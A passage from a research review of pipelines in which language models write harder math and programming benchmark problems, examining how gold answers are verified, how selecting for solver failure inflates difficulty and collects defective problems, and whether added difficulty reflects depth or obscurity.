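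CHASE produced fewer faults than rewriting. When Patel and colleagues applied Evol-Instruct to GSM8K problems, with the same proportion of filtering, 34 of 100 new problems were ambiguous or had a wrong answer. In CHASE, they found 7 faults in 100 mathematics problems, 3 in programming and 6 in the document questions. The rewritten mathematics problems were also easier. Three leading models solved 82.5% to 88.9% of them, compared with 59.8% to 65.4% on CHASE. But CHASE has a verifier at every step and the baseline was direct prompting, so the checks may explain the lower fault rate as much as the order of construction does.

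### Mutating the reference solution

BenchEvolver provides a closer test of the order. Its main seeds come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems that the best models now mostly solve. The highest score on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard was 90.5% in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

The author model receives the seed's reference solution, rewrites it around one new algorithmic idea, and explains why the old solution no longer works. It is instructed to treat the code, not the original story, as the main source. It then writes the statement and test inputs, and the pipeline runs the new program to produce the expected outputs. After independent checks that the statement and program agree, two models each attempt the problem four times. The pipeline accepts the problem only if their pass rate puts it at least one difficulty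 level above the seed and no lower than the version it came from. An accepted problem becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. Each seed gets up to ten rounds.

For each seed, the pipeline also records which changes succeeded, which failed and why, and what mistakes the panel made. A second record lists the ideas accepted across all seeds. An idea that has already been used must produce a larger gain in difficulty to be accepted again. Without this rule, an author that found one effective trick could apply it to every seed.

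One series of rewrites begins with finding the largest value that occurs exactly once in a list. In the next version, the solver must do this for up to 500,000 stretches of the list, and in the one after that, for paths through a tree. Counting each stretch from scratch could take 250 billion steps, so the solver needs a different algorithm. BenchEvolver prompts for this kind of change and has a model review the result for artificial difficulty, but its published acceptance rule doesn't include running the old program on the new tests to confirm that it fails.

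The researchers compared three versions of the pipeline with the same author, GPT-5.4 mini, and the same 65 seeds.

| Version | Seeds that produced an accepted problem | Share of accepted problems judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| Statement first | 29 (45%) | 79.3% |
| Solution first, without memory | 37 (57%) | 86.2% |
| Full method | 45 (69%) | 97.7% |

Both the solution-first order and the memory seem to help. But each version may have only a few dozen accepted problems, so the difference between 79.3% and 86.2% could easily be chance, though the gap between the first and last versions probably isn't. The model Claude Opus 4.7 judged validity. With three other authors, the full method's validity ranged from 89.9% to 96.7%, so 97.7% was its highest result on these problems.

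For a harder test, the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write problems and a panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to solve them. They started from difficult LiveCodeBench problems that the panel solved reliably, and 43 of these seeds produced 55 new problems. Average pass@1 over eight solvers fell from 87.0% on the seeds to 45.7% on the new problems.

| Solver | Part in making the problems | Seeds | New problems | Change in points |
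|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Author and panel | 96.5% | 56.8% | −39.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Panel | 94.8% | 49.7% | −45.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 97.1% | 62.3% | −34.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 87.8% | 50.5% | −37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 82.0% | 43.2% | −38.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 79.7% | 21.7% | −58.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 83.7% | 23.2% | −60.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | None | 74.4% | 58.6% | −15.8 |

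The score of the model that wrote the problems itself fell by almost 40 points. Gemini 3 Flash wrote another set from medium problems, and its score fell from 88.0% to 67.1%. Both models therefore wrote problems that they often failed to solve, which Patel and colleagues had argued is difficult when the statement is written first. Having written the solution doesn't help a model later, because it sees only the statement when it tries to solve the problem.

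### What the programming experts found

The researchers also asked six experts in competitive programming to review 100 lineages, each consisting of a seed and the problems derived from it. The lineages contained 72 different seeds and 207 new problems. The problems were unlabeled, so the experts didn't know which one was the seed. For each problem, they listed the algorithms it needs, rated it from 1 to 5, and estimated the rating it would have on Codeforces, a contest website. Contestants there have an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own.

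| Measure | Seeds | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Novelty | 2.21 | 3.10 |
| Difficulty | 1.83 | 3.21 |
| Median Codeforces rating | 1125 | 2100 |
| Categories of algorithm | 19 | 30 |

The experts rated the new problems as much harder but slightly clearer, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come mainly from convoluted wording. The problems may be clearer because the prompt for writing statements requires explicit limits for every input and a rule for every tie.

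The evidence on algorithms is a little weaker than it looks, because there are almost three times as many new problems as seeds, and a larger collection will usually contain more categories even if its problems are no more varied. A fairer comparison would count the categories in 72 new problems drawn at random. The result for individual lineages is more convincing, because 95.6% gained at least one category that their seed lacked, and the average gain was 2.54. (That percentage can't describe exactly 100 lineages, so it presumably covers fewer, such as 86 of 90.) Most of the rewrites therefore changed the method and not just the wording or the size of the input. But many of the added methods, such as standard ways of handling paths in a tree, are in textbooks, so they may add little depth for a strong solver.

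### How selection exaggerates the drop

BenchEvolver starts from seeds that the panel solved and keeps rewrites that the panel failed more often. Some of those failures are bad luck, so part of the drop in solve rate comes from the selection. Suppose two solvers each make four attempts at a rewrite with a true solve rate of 80%, and the pipeline accepts the rewrite if at most five of the eight attempts succeed. It would accept such a rewrite 20% of the time, and the accepted rewrites would have an average recorded solve rate of 58%. On new attempts, that average would return to 80%. Given ten such rewrites, the pipeline would accept at least one about 90% of the time.

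Luck is a much poorer explanation when the true solve rate is close to 100%. At 97%, ten tries would produce an accepted problem by luck only about 1% of the time. BenchEvolver's seeds were near this level, so most of its accepted rewrites must be harder than their seeds, though the increase in difficulty may be smaller than the panel's recorded scores suggest.

Having the same solvers attempt the accepted problems again, and counting only the new attempts, would remove the luck. This matters even when the first test used many attempts. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed in all 128 attempts. In 128 new attempts per problem, the same model solved 19.5% of the problems at least once, so many were very hard but not impossible for it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing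 it 128 times in a row, and then a 72% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128 attempts.

The size of the correction depends on how researchers select the problems. *Phantom Gains* (2026) selected problems whose solve rate over eight attempts was near the middle of the scale. Their solve rate averaged 52.2% in the selection run and 55.2% over 128 new attempts. Good and bad luck largely cancel when researchers select problems near the middle, but not when they keep only the problems with the most failures.

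A repeat test doesn't show whether a problem is hard in general or only exploits a weakness of the panel. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used 18 older language models in turn to filter easy questions out of existing tests. Stronger filtering models left questions that were harder for almost all the models, but the filtering model's own score fell disproportionately, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of filter. *DRBENCHER* (2026) repeated its difficulty filter with a different and weaker model. The second filter kept 78.8% of the questions that had passed the first, so about one in five had depended on which model did the filtering.

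The remedy is to measure the drop on models that took no part in the selection. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) did this for factual questions, keeping those that five open-weight models had all failed and then testing proprietary models on them. BenchEvolver's results allow a similar comparison, since six of the eight solvers weren't on the panel for the hard problems. Their scores fell by 40.9 points on average, compared with 42.4 for the two panel models. Bad luck or weaknesses specific to the panel therefore explain little of the overall drop.

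But four of the six come from the same two companies as the panel. Zhao and colleagues found that models of one family tend to fail on the same reversed problems, so these four may share the panel's weaknesses. The scores of the other two, from DeepSeek and Qwen, fell by 38.2 points on average, but by very different amounts. Qwen 3.7 Max had the lowest score of the eight on the seeds and the second highest on the new problems, where it slightly outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences in time limits or reasoning settings might contribute, but Phang and colleagues' results would also predict a change of order like this. The new problems are clearly harder for all eight models, but less reliable for comparing the panel models with others.

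Neither test detects defective problems, because fresh solvers fail on those too, and neither separates the author's contribution from the filter's. To separate them, researchers would have to report the solve rate on all valid rewrites, including those the pipeline rejected as too easy. For CHASE's mathematics problems, the rough figures before filtering suggest that including the rejected rewrites would change the solve rate considerably.

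## Can a model write a problem it cannot solve, and who then checks the answer?

Fresh attempts and new solvers can't distinguish a hard problem from a defective one, so a verifier has to check the problem and its gold answer directly. This is most difficult when the model that wrote the problem can't solve it either. Peng and colleagues doubt that models often write such problems, because a model struggles to write questions much harder than those it can reliably reason about, a limit they call the "generator capacity ceiling". If they are right, a model can write hard problems for weaker solvers but not for itself or for stronger ones.

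A model may be able to write a problem it cannot solve, because posing a problem can take much less computation than solving it. For example, multiplying two primes is much easier than factoring their product. A model that starts from the primes knows the factors, but given only a large enough product, it would fail to find them like any other solver. The same can happen when the model starts from an algorithm. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, often failed to solve the problems it had written for *BenchEvolver*.

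An author can even pose a question without having an answer. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), models challenge each other with puzzles written as short programs. Each program checks a proposed solution, and the solver has to find an input that passes. A program for factoring, for example, would multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the given number. Henniger and Poesia point out that open mathematical problems also fit this format. One is finding a loop other than 4, 2, 1 in the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A few lines of code can check a proposed loop, but they don't show how to find one.

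The ceiling therefore can't strictly limit which problems a model can pose. It more plausibly limits which ones the model can verify, and Patel and colleagues objected to writing the statement first for this reason. A model that can't solve its own problem may not notice that the problem has no answer.

### Authors that get their own problems wrong

The most direct evidence that models write problems they can't solve comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, a pipeline for programming contest problems. It works in four steps:

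1. The pipeline picks a random problem from Codeforces with a rating below 2200, and the author model adds, removes or changes some of its conditions.
2. Along with the new statement, the author writes two solutions. One is a fast reference solution, and the other is a brute-force program that is too slow for large inputs but unlikely to be wrong.
3. The pipeline builds test inputs, including every small case, random and extreme cases, and cases designed to make slow methods run out of time.
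4. It runs both programs and keeps the problem only if their answers agree on every test that the brute-force program can finish.

This comparison raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. Zhou and colleagues report that it "filters out 27% of error-prone problems", which could mean 27% of the problems with wrong solutions or 27% of all problems. Under the first reading, the share of correct solutions would have risen only to about 89%. The second reading is consistent with the reported 94%, but it implies that out of 1,000 problems, the comparison would have discarded about 96 with wrong reference solutions and 174 with correct ones. Some of the 174 may have had small bugs, because the human graders counted a solution as correct if its main idea was right.

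About 4.2% of the problems were sound and solvable by people or other models, although the model that wrote them got the solution wrong. So a model can write a valid problem and fail to solve it, but the failure here is a wrong reference solution, and the model might well succeed on another attempt. For about 5% of the problems, the model's solve rate was between 10% and 50%, so the boundary between problems it can and can't solve is gradual. If the 4.2% and the 86% describe the same set, only about three in ten of the problems with wrong reference solutions were known to be solvable. The pipeline discards these problems because the two programs disagree, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that experts had to do laborious checks to find them.

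The published example seems to be defective. Two restaurant chains want to open branches in a town whose road network has no loops, with at most one restaurant per junction. Neighbouring junctions can't have restaurants of different chains, and junctions exactly two roads apart can't have restaurants of the same chain. Both chains must open at least one branch. The solver must find the largest possible total and every way of dividing it between the chains. For five junctions in a row, the sample answer in the problem statement has three restaurants, two for one chain and one for the other. But if one chain takes the first two junctions and the other takes the last two, the town has four restaurants and breaks no rule. A solver who finds the correct answer will see that it contradicts the sample, and may look for a rule that doesn't exist.

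MathDuels, by Xu and colleagues, has two simpler examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a valid question about an integral operator but got the answer wrong, while 15 of 17 other models correctly answered 1/π. Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers from 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave the answer as 199, but the correct answer is 98.

The strange list of differences describes a circle. If the numbers are arranged like the hours on a clock, those that differ by 1 or 11 are neighbours, and those that differ by 2 or 10 are two places apart. The members of a subset must therefore be at least three places apart around the clock, which makes them easy to count:

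- There is 1 empty subset, and there are 12 subsets with one number.
- For pairs, each number rules out itself and the two nearest numbers on either side, which leaves 7 partners. This gives 12 × 7 / 2 = 42 pairs.
- For three numbers, the gaps around the clock must each be at least 3 and add up to 12. There are 10 ways to choose the gaps in order and 12 starting points, and each subset is counted three times, so there are 12 × 10 / 3 = 40.
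- For four numbers, every gap must be exactly 3, which gives 3 subsets.

The total is 1 + 12 + 42 + 40 + 3 = 98. Kimi's answer of 199 would be too large even without the circle, because forbidding only the differences 1 and 2 leaves 129 subsets, and forbidding more differences can only reduce the count. There are also 199 ways to choose from 11 places on a circle so that no two chosen places are neighbours, so Kimi may have reproduced the answer to a related problem.

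The question has some depth because the solver has to notice the circle, but it isn't very hard. Xu and colleagues report a pass rate of 16 out of 19, and a program can check all 4,096 subsets almost instantly. A wrong gold answer may therefore mean only that the author didn't check its work. It doesn't show that the problem is beyond its author or hard for anyone else.

Such mistakes are common when the author is trying to write something difficult. In the puzzle duels, the author loses the round unless it supplies a solution that passes its own program. The win rates that Henniger and Poesia published for 18 models imply that the author's solution failed in roughly 28% of rounds, the opponent solved the puzzle in about 56%, and the author supplied a working solution and defeated the opponent in the remaining 16%. GPT-5.4 managed this in 60.4% of its rounds as author and GPT-4o in 0.1%.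 A failed solution doesn't prove that the puzzle has none, and some solutions failed because of code errors or because they took too long to check. But even the strongest models sometimes overestimated what they could solve.

### How selecting for failure collects defects

A small share of defective problems can become a large share of the problems that a solver fails. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated problems are defective, and a solver fails all of them. If it also fails 10% of the 950 valid problems, or 95, then 50 of its 145 failures (34%) are on defective problems.

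A better solver makes this worse. If it fails only 2% of the valid problems, it has 19 genuine failures, and 50 of the 69 failed problems, or 72%, are defective. The author's work is no worse than before, but there are fewer genuine failures to dilute the defects. In general, if a share b of the problems is defective and the solver fails a share f of the valid ones, the defective share of the failures is

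b / (b + (1 − b)f).

If 5% of the generated problems are defective, defects make up more than half of the failures once the solver fails fewer than about 5.3% of the valid problems. Requiring several failures in a row also raises the share of defects. A valid problem with a solve rate of 50% goes unsolved in four attempts only 6% of the time, whereas a defective one always goes unsolved.

A verifier helps, but it can miss defective problems and reject valid ones. Suppose it examines only the failed problems and catches 80% of the 50 defective ones, leaving 10.

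| Check on the failed problems | Defective share if solvers fail 10% of valid problems | Defective share if solvers fail 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 72% |
| Catches 80% of defective problems, rejects 10% of valid ones | 10% | 37% |
| Catches 80% of defective problems, rejects 50% of valid ones | 17% | 51% |

The last row matters because a strong solver failed every valid problem in this set, so a verifier of similar ability may also find them impossible. In the right-hand column, such a verifier keeps about 20 of the original 1,000 problems, and half of these are defective. A second verifier that also misses 20% of defects would reduce the 10 defective problems to 2 if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but would remove none if both missed the same defects.

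The calculation assumes that every solver fails every defective problem, which is slightly pessimistic. A solver can guess what the author meant, or make the same mistake as the author and match a wrong gold answer.

Data from tasks written by people show a similar pattern. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software faults from GitHub. The solver sees a description of the fault, and hidden tests decide whether its repair is correct. This format has the same weakness as a generated problem, because a test can reject a correct repair, for example by calling an internal function that the description never mentions.

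Two models examined each condition in the tests. Zhang and colleagues counted an error only if the tests rejected a different repair that followed the description and the models judged reasonable. In a sample of 512 tasks, a small 9-billion-parameter model failed 77 tasks in all eight attempts. Of these, 57 (74%) had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of the tasks the model sometimes solved. Two of the researchers then judged 45 of the suspect conditions without knowing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that the description left the matter open in 33 cases, including all eight from tasks the small model had never solved.

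When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to a task's description, the small model solved the task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. Adding one sentence to one task's description raised its successes from zero to seven. These tasks had looked hard because their descriptions left out information the solver needed.

The 20% figure also means that discarding every unsolved task leaves many defects behind. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two sets of new tasks than models trained on the originals, but dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. Defects also made some tasks look easier than they were, since at least 26% of the distinct repairs that passed the tests were wrong.

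Some researchers treat a strong model's failure on a problem as a sign that the problem may be flawed. In *X-Coder* (2026), GPT-5 at high effort passed every test on 67% of the generated programming tasks, but passed less than a fifth of the tests on 3.1% of them. The paper treats the tasks in this second group as likely to be ambiguous, unsolvable or wrongly labelled. That suspicion is reasonable, since GPT-5 was among the strongest solvers available. But discarding the whole group would also remove any valid problems that were too hard for GPT-5, which are the problems this work is meant to produce.

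Someone has to examine each failure individually. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 27 questions where the task was to choose the better of two responses and every generative model in its panel disagreed with the reference. Some references were wrong. In one case, the response marked as better miscopied a continued fraction that the other response copied correctly. Other disagreements were matters of taste, such as a choice between two correct solutions that differed only in formatting.

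### Checking the statement without the answer

The least demanding check is to read the problem statement for missing or contradictory information. In Peng and colleagues' CoDiQ, Qwen3-32B judges whether a problem is complete, consistent and has a determinate answer, without having to find that answer. This makes sense in principle, because a verifier may be able to judge something it couldn't produce. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes cases in which a model failed a problem but correctly judged that someone else's solution contained no error. In other cases, models solved a problem but failed to find the first mistake in another solution. Still, the abilities to solve problems and to assess solutions were strongly related, and CoDiQ gives its verifier no solution to examine.

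Three experts with doctoral training audited a sample of CoDiQ's problems and judged 82% of the accepted ones sound and 90% of the rejected ones unsound. The precision of these percentages is uncertain because the sample is 200 problems in the main text but 300 in the appendix, and the figures for agreement among the experts also differ slightly.

An 18% fault rate is high for anyone who plans to select the hardest problems. If solvers failed all the unsound problems and 10% of the sound ones, then out of 1,000 accepted problems they would fail 180 unsound ones and 82 sound ones, so 69% of the failures would come from unsound problems. The real share would probably be lower, because solvers can sometimes guess the intended meaning of a problem that an expert would reject as unclear. Whatever method supplied the gold answers would add further errors.

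The verifier also made mistakes in the other direction. In the sample, 10% of the rejected problems were logically sound but beyond the verifier's ability, so it judged them unsolvable. Peng and colleagues call this the "Verifier Paradox" and conclude that their pipeline's upper limit depends on the verifier. A stronger problem-writing model wouldn't help much if the same verifier kept rejecting its best problems. The evidence is thin, since that 10% would be only 10 to 15 problems if half the sample came from rejected ones. But the same rate among the 26,122 rewrites that the check judged unsolvable would mean about 2,600 sound problems lost.

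Human judges can also mistake hard problems for unsolvable ones, as evaluators sometimes did when rating generated physics problems for solvability and difficulty in *Agentic Retrieval and Reinforcement Learned Equation Chains* (2026). The CoDiQ experts may have done the same, in which case the true share of sound problems among the verifier's rejections would be higher than 10%.

### Checking the answer against the solvers

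Xu and colleagues send a MathDuels problem to the verifier, GPT-5.4, only when at least one solver's answer differs from the author's. The verifier receives the statement, the author's answer, the solvers' different answers and their reasoning. It decides whether the problem has a unique, well-defined solution and, if so, which answer is correct. If it chooses a solver's answer, that becomes the new gold answer, as happened when 98 replaced 199 for Kimi's question.

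The verifier therefore never checked the 39% of problems that every solver answered as the author did. Skipping them saves effort at little risk, because an answer on which all these models agree is probably right, and nobody will select these problems for being hard. The verifier examined all the others and excluded 11 of them.

The most difficult case for this method is when every solver disagrees with the author, because the problem may be very hard or the author's answer may be wrong. The verifier decides these cases too, but the paper's notation allows it to choose only among the solvers' answers. Taken literally, this means that when only the author can answer a valid problem, the verifier would have to exclude the problem or replace the correct answer with a wrong one, which would credit at least one solver with solving it. The paper mentions elsewhere that its ratings must handle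 problems that nobody solves, so in practice the verifier can presumably keep the author's answer. Even then, it has to recognise a solution that none of the solvers found, without seeing the author's reasoning.

The verifier, GPT-5.4, was also a contestant in the duel and its highest-rated solver. Whenever it judged another model's problem, one of the answers was its own. If GPT-5.4 was biased toward its own reasoning, it would raise its own solver rating and wrongly replace some correct gold answers.

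Xu and colleagues tested this by repeating the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, another contestant. The two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem in 97.5% of cases. This would mean little if exclusions were as rare here as in the main duel, because two verifiers that each excluded five problems, with none in common, would still agree on 97.6% of the 414. But exclusions may have been much more common in this set, which would make the agreement more meaningful. The verifiers reportedly chose different answers on only two problems, or 0.6% of those both kept, so both must have kept only about 330. The number of problems each verifier excluded would show how meaningful the agreement is.

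Xu and colleagues solved the two problems where the chosen answers differed by hand, and found that each verifier had been wrong once. When each verifier made two more attempts and the researchers took the majority answer, both mistakes disappeared. Repeating the check can therefore remove occasional slips with little extra work, though it can't remove an error that a verifier makes consistently.

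### Checking by running programs

Programming problems can be checked with less reliance on a model's judgement, by comparing the outputs of a reference solution and a brute-force program. The two programs usually work in different ways, so they are unlikely to make the same calculation mistake. But in AutoCode the same model writes the statement and both programs together. If it leaves a rule out of the statement, both programs may still follow that rule and agree, while every solver who reads the statement gets the problem wrong.

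*BenchEvolver* guards against this by checking the reference solution against two other sources of answers that cannot see it. One model writes a brute-force program from the problem statement alone, and another works out the public examples by reading the statement. If all three sources agree on these examples, the problem moves on. Otherwise, the pattern of disagreement helps locate the fault. If the reference solution disagrees with both of the others, this suggests that either it or the statement is wrong. If the brute-force program disagrees with the other two, the program is probably at fault. The pipeline allows three repairs in total before rejecting the problem. It also runs the brute-force program on the hidden tests that are small enough, and treats any difference in output as a counterexample to investigate.

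This check doesn't cover large inputs, because the brute-force program can't finish running on them. A reference solution that is right on small cases but overflows on large numbers could therefore pass. It would produce wrong gold answers for the tests that separate strong solvers from weak ones.

For scientific programming, where a brute-force solution is often impossible, BenchEvolver has a model solve the task from the statement alone. The statement passes if the best of three attempts satisfies at least half of the tests. The threshold is low because the check is meant to find gaps in the statement, not to verify the science. The paper acknowledges that a model solving its own task may miss the same numerical problems that the reference solution misses. In later reviews, 88.9% to 98.2% of the accepted scientific tasks were valid, depending on who wrote them.

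Test inputs also need checking. Suppose a problem asks for two perpendicular line segments of length at least K inside a 4-by-4 square, and guarantees that they exist. The diagonals are about 5.66 long, so K = 5 is a legal input, but K = 6 violates the guarantee, and a correct program might crash or print nonsense. AutoCode therefore has a model write three programs that detect illegal inputs, tests them on 40 examples, 30 of which are almost legal, and keeps the best program.

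A solver's apparent failure rate on a programming problem can depend heavily on who wrote the tests, even when people wrote the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that four existing collections of tests rejected between 25.8% and 46.3% of human solutions that the contest sites had accepted, often because the tests contained illegal inputs. AutoCode's tests for the same problems rejected 14.1%. On 720 newer problems, with solutions written by models, AutoCode's tests rejected 1.2%.

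### What happens to the problems that nobody solves

The methods differ most in how they treat valid problems at the limit of a model's ability, both those answered incorrectly by the model that wrote them and those that every solver fails.

| Method | Valid problem with a wrong answer from the author | Valid problem that every solver fails |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCode (Zhou and colleagues) | Discarded if the two programs disagree | Kept if the two programs agree |
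| MathDuels (Xu and colleagues) | Kept with a corrected answer if the verifier finds one among the solvers' answers | Depends on the verifier |
| *BenchEvolver* | Repaired up to three times, then rejected | Left out of the final benchmark and the training set |
| CoDiQ (Peng and colleagues) | No answer to check | Kept if the verifier considers it solvable |
| Puzzle duels (Henniger and Poesia) | The author loses the round | The author wins the round |

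BenchEvolver excludes from its published benchmark any problem with an average solve rate below 5%, because such problems may be degenerate. Human reviewers also had to find each problem correct and give it at least 3 out of 5 for quality and novelty. Of 90 new problems, 64 met all the conditions. The training problems also had to have a solve rate above zero. Excluding problems with very low solve rates is a sensible way to keep out defects, but it means the benchmark can't contain a problem that is beyond all the solvers.

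The puzzle duels can safely keep such problems because a program checks the author's solution. If the solution passes, the puzzle is solvable, even if no other model solves it. The checking program is also the complete statement of the puzzle, so it can't conflict with a hidden gold answer. But the format works only when a program can check a solution quickly. It suits factoring, where multiplication confirms the answer, but not Kimi's question, because confirming that there are exactly 98 subsets requires counting them or proving the total.

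## Does the added difficulty lie in depth or in obscurity?

A problem can be completely stated and have a correct gold answer, yet still be hard for an uninteresting reason. It may ask for too many small things at once, or depend on a fact few people know. Researchers disagree about how much of the added difficulty is worth having.

### The case that much of it is artificial

*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on experience reviewing tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents do technical work through a command line. Many submitters start with instructions that an agent can follow and delete words until it fails, so the agent has to guess what the deleted words required. Other tasks demand such an elaborate output format that an agent fails for putting a dollar sign in front of a correct amount. Others ask for too many small deliverables, each easy on its own, which gives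 the agent many chances to make a mistake. When reviewers fix a fault, a very hard task sometimes becomes very easy.

Most of these tasks are obscure or defective, and the wide ones add work. Bercovich rejects misleading hints ("A tricky puzzle is just tricky") but accepts width when the point of the task is to coordinate its parts.

The essay gives no counts, so it can't establish how much of the difficulty is artificial. Its tasks came from people, who sometimes built them with an AI model, but automatic pipelines can also produce artificial difficulty. If a pipeline changes a problem until a solver fails and checks nothing else, deleting a requirement counts as much as adding a new idea. Chen and colleagues found stricter answer formats among the changes in their hardened mathematics problems.

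### Short problems that stay hard

The opposing case rests on problems that are short, clear and still hard. Xu and colleagues describe two MathDuels problems that GPT-5.2 wrote. In one, the solver counts the ways to colour the 12 corners of a regular polygon red, blue and green, with four of each colour and no two neighbours alike. Going round the polygon, each ordered pair of colours, such as red followed by blue, must occur exactly twice. Colourings that differ only by a rotation or reflection count as one. Only 11 of 19 models solved it. (Each problem had 18 solvers, so the counts out of 19 presumably include the model that wrote it.)

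The answer is 27. One way to find it is to treat the colours as three towns, with a one-way road in each direction between every two. A valid colouring is then a round trip of 12 steps that uses each of the six roads exactly twice. A standard formula for such trips gives 486 colourings when the corners are numbered, and allowing for symmetry reduces these to 27. The problem has some depth, because its statement doesn't mention towns or trips. However, a solver can also make a mistake in the symmetry step, and a program can find the answer by trying all 531,441 colourings, so the failures weren't necessarily due to a lack of insight.

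17 of 19 models solved GPT-5.2's other problem, although it looks much harder. It asks for the second homotopy group of a space, which roughly records the different ways to wrap a sphere inside that space. To construct the space, one starts with four spheres, glues on a ball, and then joins the result to itself in a construction called a mapping torus. The mapping torus doesn't change the group, so the solver can ignore it and the map specified for it. The group then follows directly from how the ball is attached.

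Xu and colleagues conclude that advanced theory makes a problem hard to write correctly but often easy to solve, because a solver that recognises the theory has a method to follow. Obscure vocabulary seems to do little to hinder models trained on the textbooks. The pair is only weak evidence, since each solver had one attempt and a gap of six solvers could be partly luck.

The contrast between strong and weak authors is similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest author, wrote a problem whose answer is the number of different groups that have 2,024 elements and a commutator subgroup containing every element of odd order. (A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and its commutator subgroup reflects how much the result depends on which operation comes first.) The answer is 15, and 8 of 19 models found it. Grok 4.20, the weakest author, wrote a problem whose answer is the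 degree of a number field built from a 91st root of unity. Two textbook formulas give 3 and 6, and the answer is their product, 18, which all 19 models found.

Gemini's problem requires both an insight and casework. Since 2,024 is 8 × 11 × 23, a group of this size has subgroups of size 8, 11 and 23. The condition forces the subgroups of size 11 and 23 to commute with each other but not with the subgroup of size 8. The solver must see this and then go through the five groups of size 8, which allow 1, 5, 2, 5 and 2 possibilities. A model could fail at either stage, and the solve rate doesn't show which.

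Xu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a contrast, so the examples don't show how often strong authors write such problems. Another of their examples of strong work seems to be defective. In this problem, written by Gemini, the solver must find the largest possible number of open sets in a certain kind of topology on 14 points. Such a topology amounts to a partial ordering of the points, and a set is open if it contains every point above each of its members. The ordering must be connected, and its longest chain must have three points.

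The printed answer, 2¹⁰ + 2⁹ + 2⁸ + 1, or 1,793, is too small for the question as printed. For example, one point can lie below all the others, with the only other relation between two of the remaining 13. An open set without the lowest point can then include or omit each of the 11 unrelated points, and can treat the related pair in three ways. That gives 2,048 × 3 = 6,144 open sets, and the full set makes 6,145. The discrepancy may be due to a misprint, but if the duel used this version, the 14 models credited with solving it were wrong.

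### A pipeline that rejects extra calculation

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Code2Math*, made the distinction between depth and labour a condition for accepting a problem. Their pipeline has three stages:

1. The author model reads a seed problem with its solution and identifies what makes it hard. It then explores variants by writing and running programs, and proposes a new problem with a full solution.
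2. A verifier looks for contradictions in the statement, then checks the solution step by step. It rejects the problem if the solution has a logical flaw, even if the problem might be solvable another way.
3. A further verifier compares the new problem with the seed and scores the change from 1 to 5. The pipeline accepts a score of 3 or more and otherwise tries again, up to 20 times.

In 100 runs with Gemini 3 Pro as author, 43% of the 646 program calls searched for constructions, counterexamples or suitable parameters, while 34% verified results or tested edge cases. An author can use such a search to find a surprising pattern and then write a question about it.

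The scoring is based on what Guo and colleagues call the "burden of discovery", the difficulty of finding the key insight. A problem that only uses larger numbers or repeats the same step more times scores 2 and fails. To score 3, a problem must not be solvable by the standard method for the seed. Higher scores require a deeper insight, and the highest score also rewards elegance.

The verifier must judge all this from the viewpoint of an experienced olympiad competitor. Its prompt includes a warning against "pseudo-difficulty based on specialized training", meaning problems that ordinary students find very hard but that trained competitors solve with a trick they have learned. The rule also fits when the solvers are language models, because their training data contains a great many such tricks.

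Under the same prompt, the key idea must be "deliberately obscured", and problems score higher if they turn standard techniques into traps. An author who hides the key idea but states the question clearly adds depth rather than obscurity, though these criteria sound like the trickiness that Bercovich objects to. In the puzzle of the missing corners, for example, the question is clear but halving the number of squares is a trap.

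One example is based on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A triangular array has n dots along each side, and exactly n lines must cover all the dots. In the original, the solver must find how many of the lines can be parallel to none of the triangle's sides. In the new version, no two lines may be parallel, and the solver must find the largest possible n.

The answer is 6. The array has 3(n − 1) dots on its boundary, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If no line runs along a side, the n lines cover at most 2n boundary dots, which isn't enough when n is greater than 3. So when n is greater than 3, at least one line must run along a side, and removing that line and its dots leaves a smaller array with n − 1 dots per side and n − 1 lines. The sides have only three directions, so this can happen at most three times, and n is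 at most 3 + 3 = 6.

The new problem is short and clear and contains a real idea, and the difficulty verifier rated it logically deeper than the original. However, the same counting argument solves both problems. A solver that already has the 2025 solution needs only one more step to solve the new version.

Guo and colleagues ran the pipeline on 100 seeds with five author models. The number of failed attempts per accepted problem varied widely, and so did the reasons for failure.

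| Author | Unsound problem or solution | Not enough added insight | Total failed attempts per accepted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.78 | 1.79 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 2.08 | 1.02 | 3.10 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.65 | 1.46 | 4.11 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.71 | 0.84 | 6.55 |

Kimi K2 mostly failed to keep the problem and solution consistent. Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 2.0 Pro usually kept them consistent, but more often proposed changes that the verifier rated too shallow.

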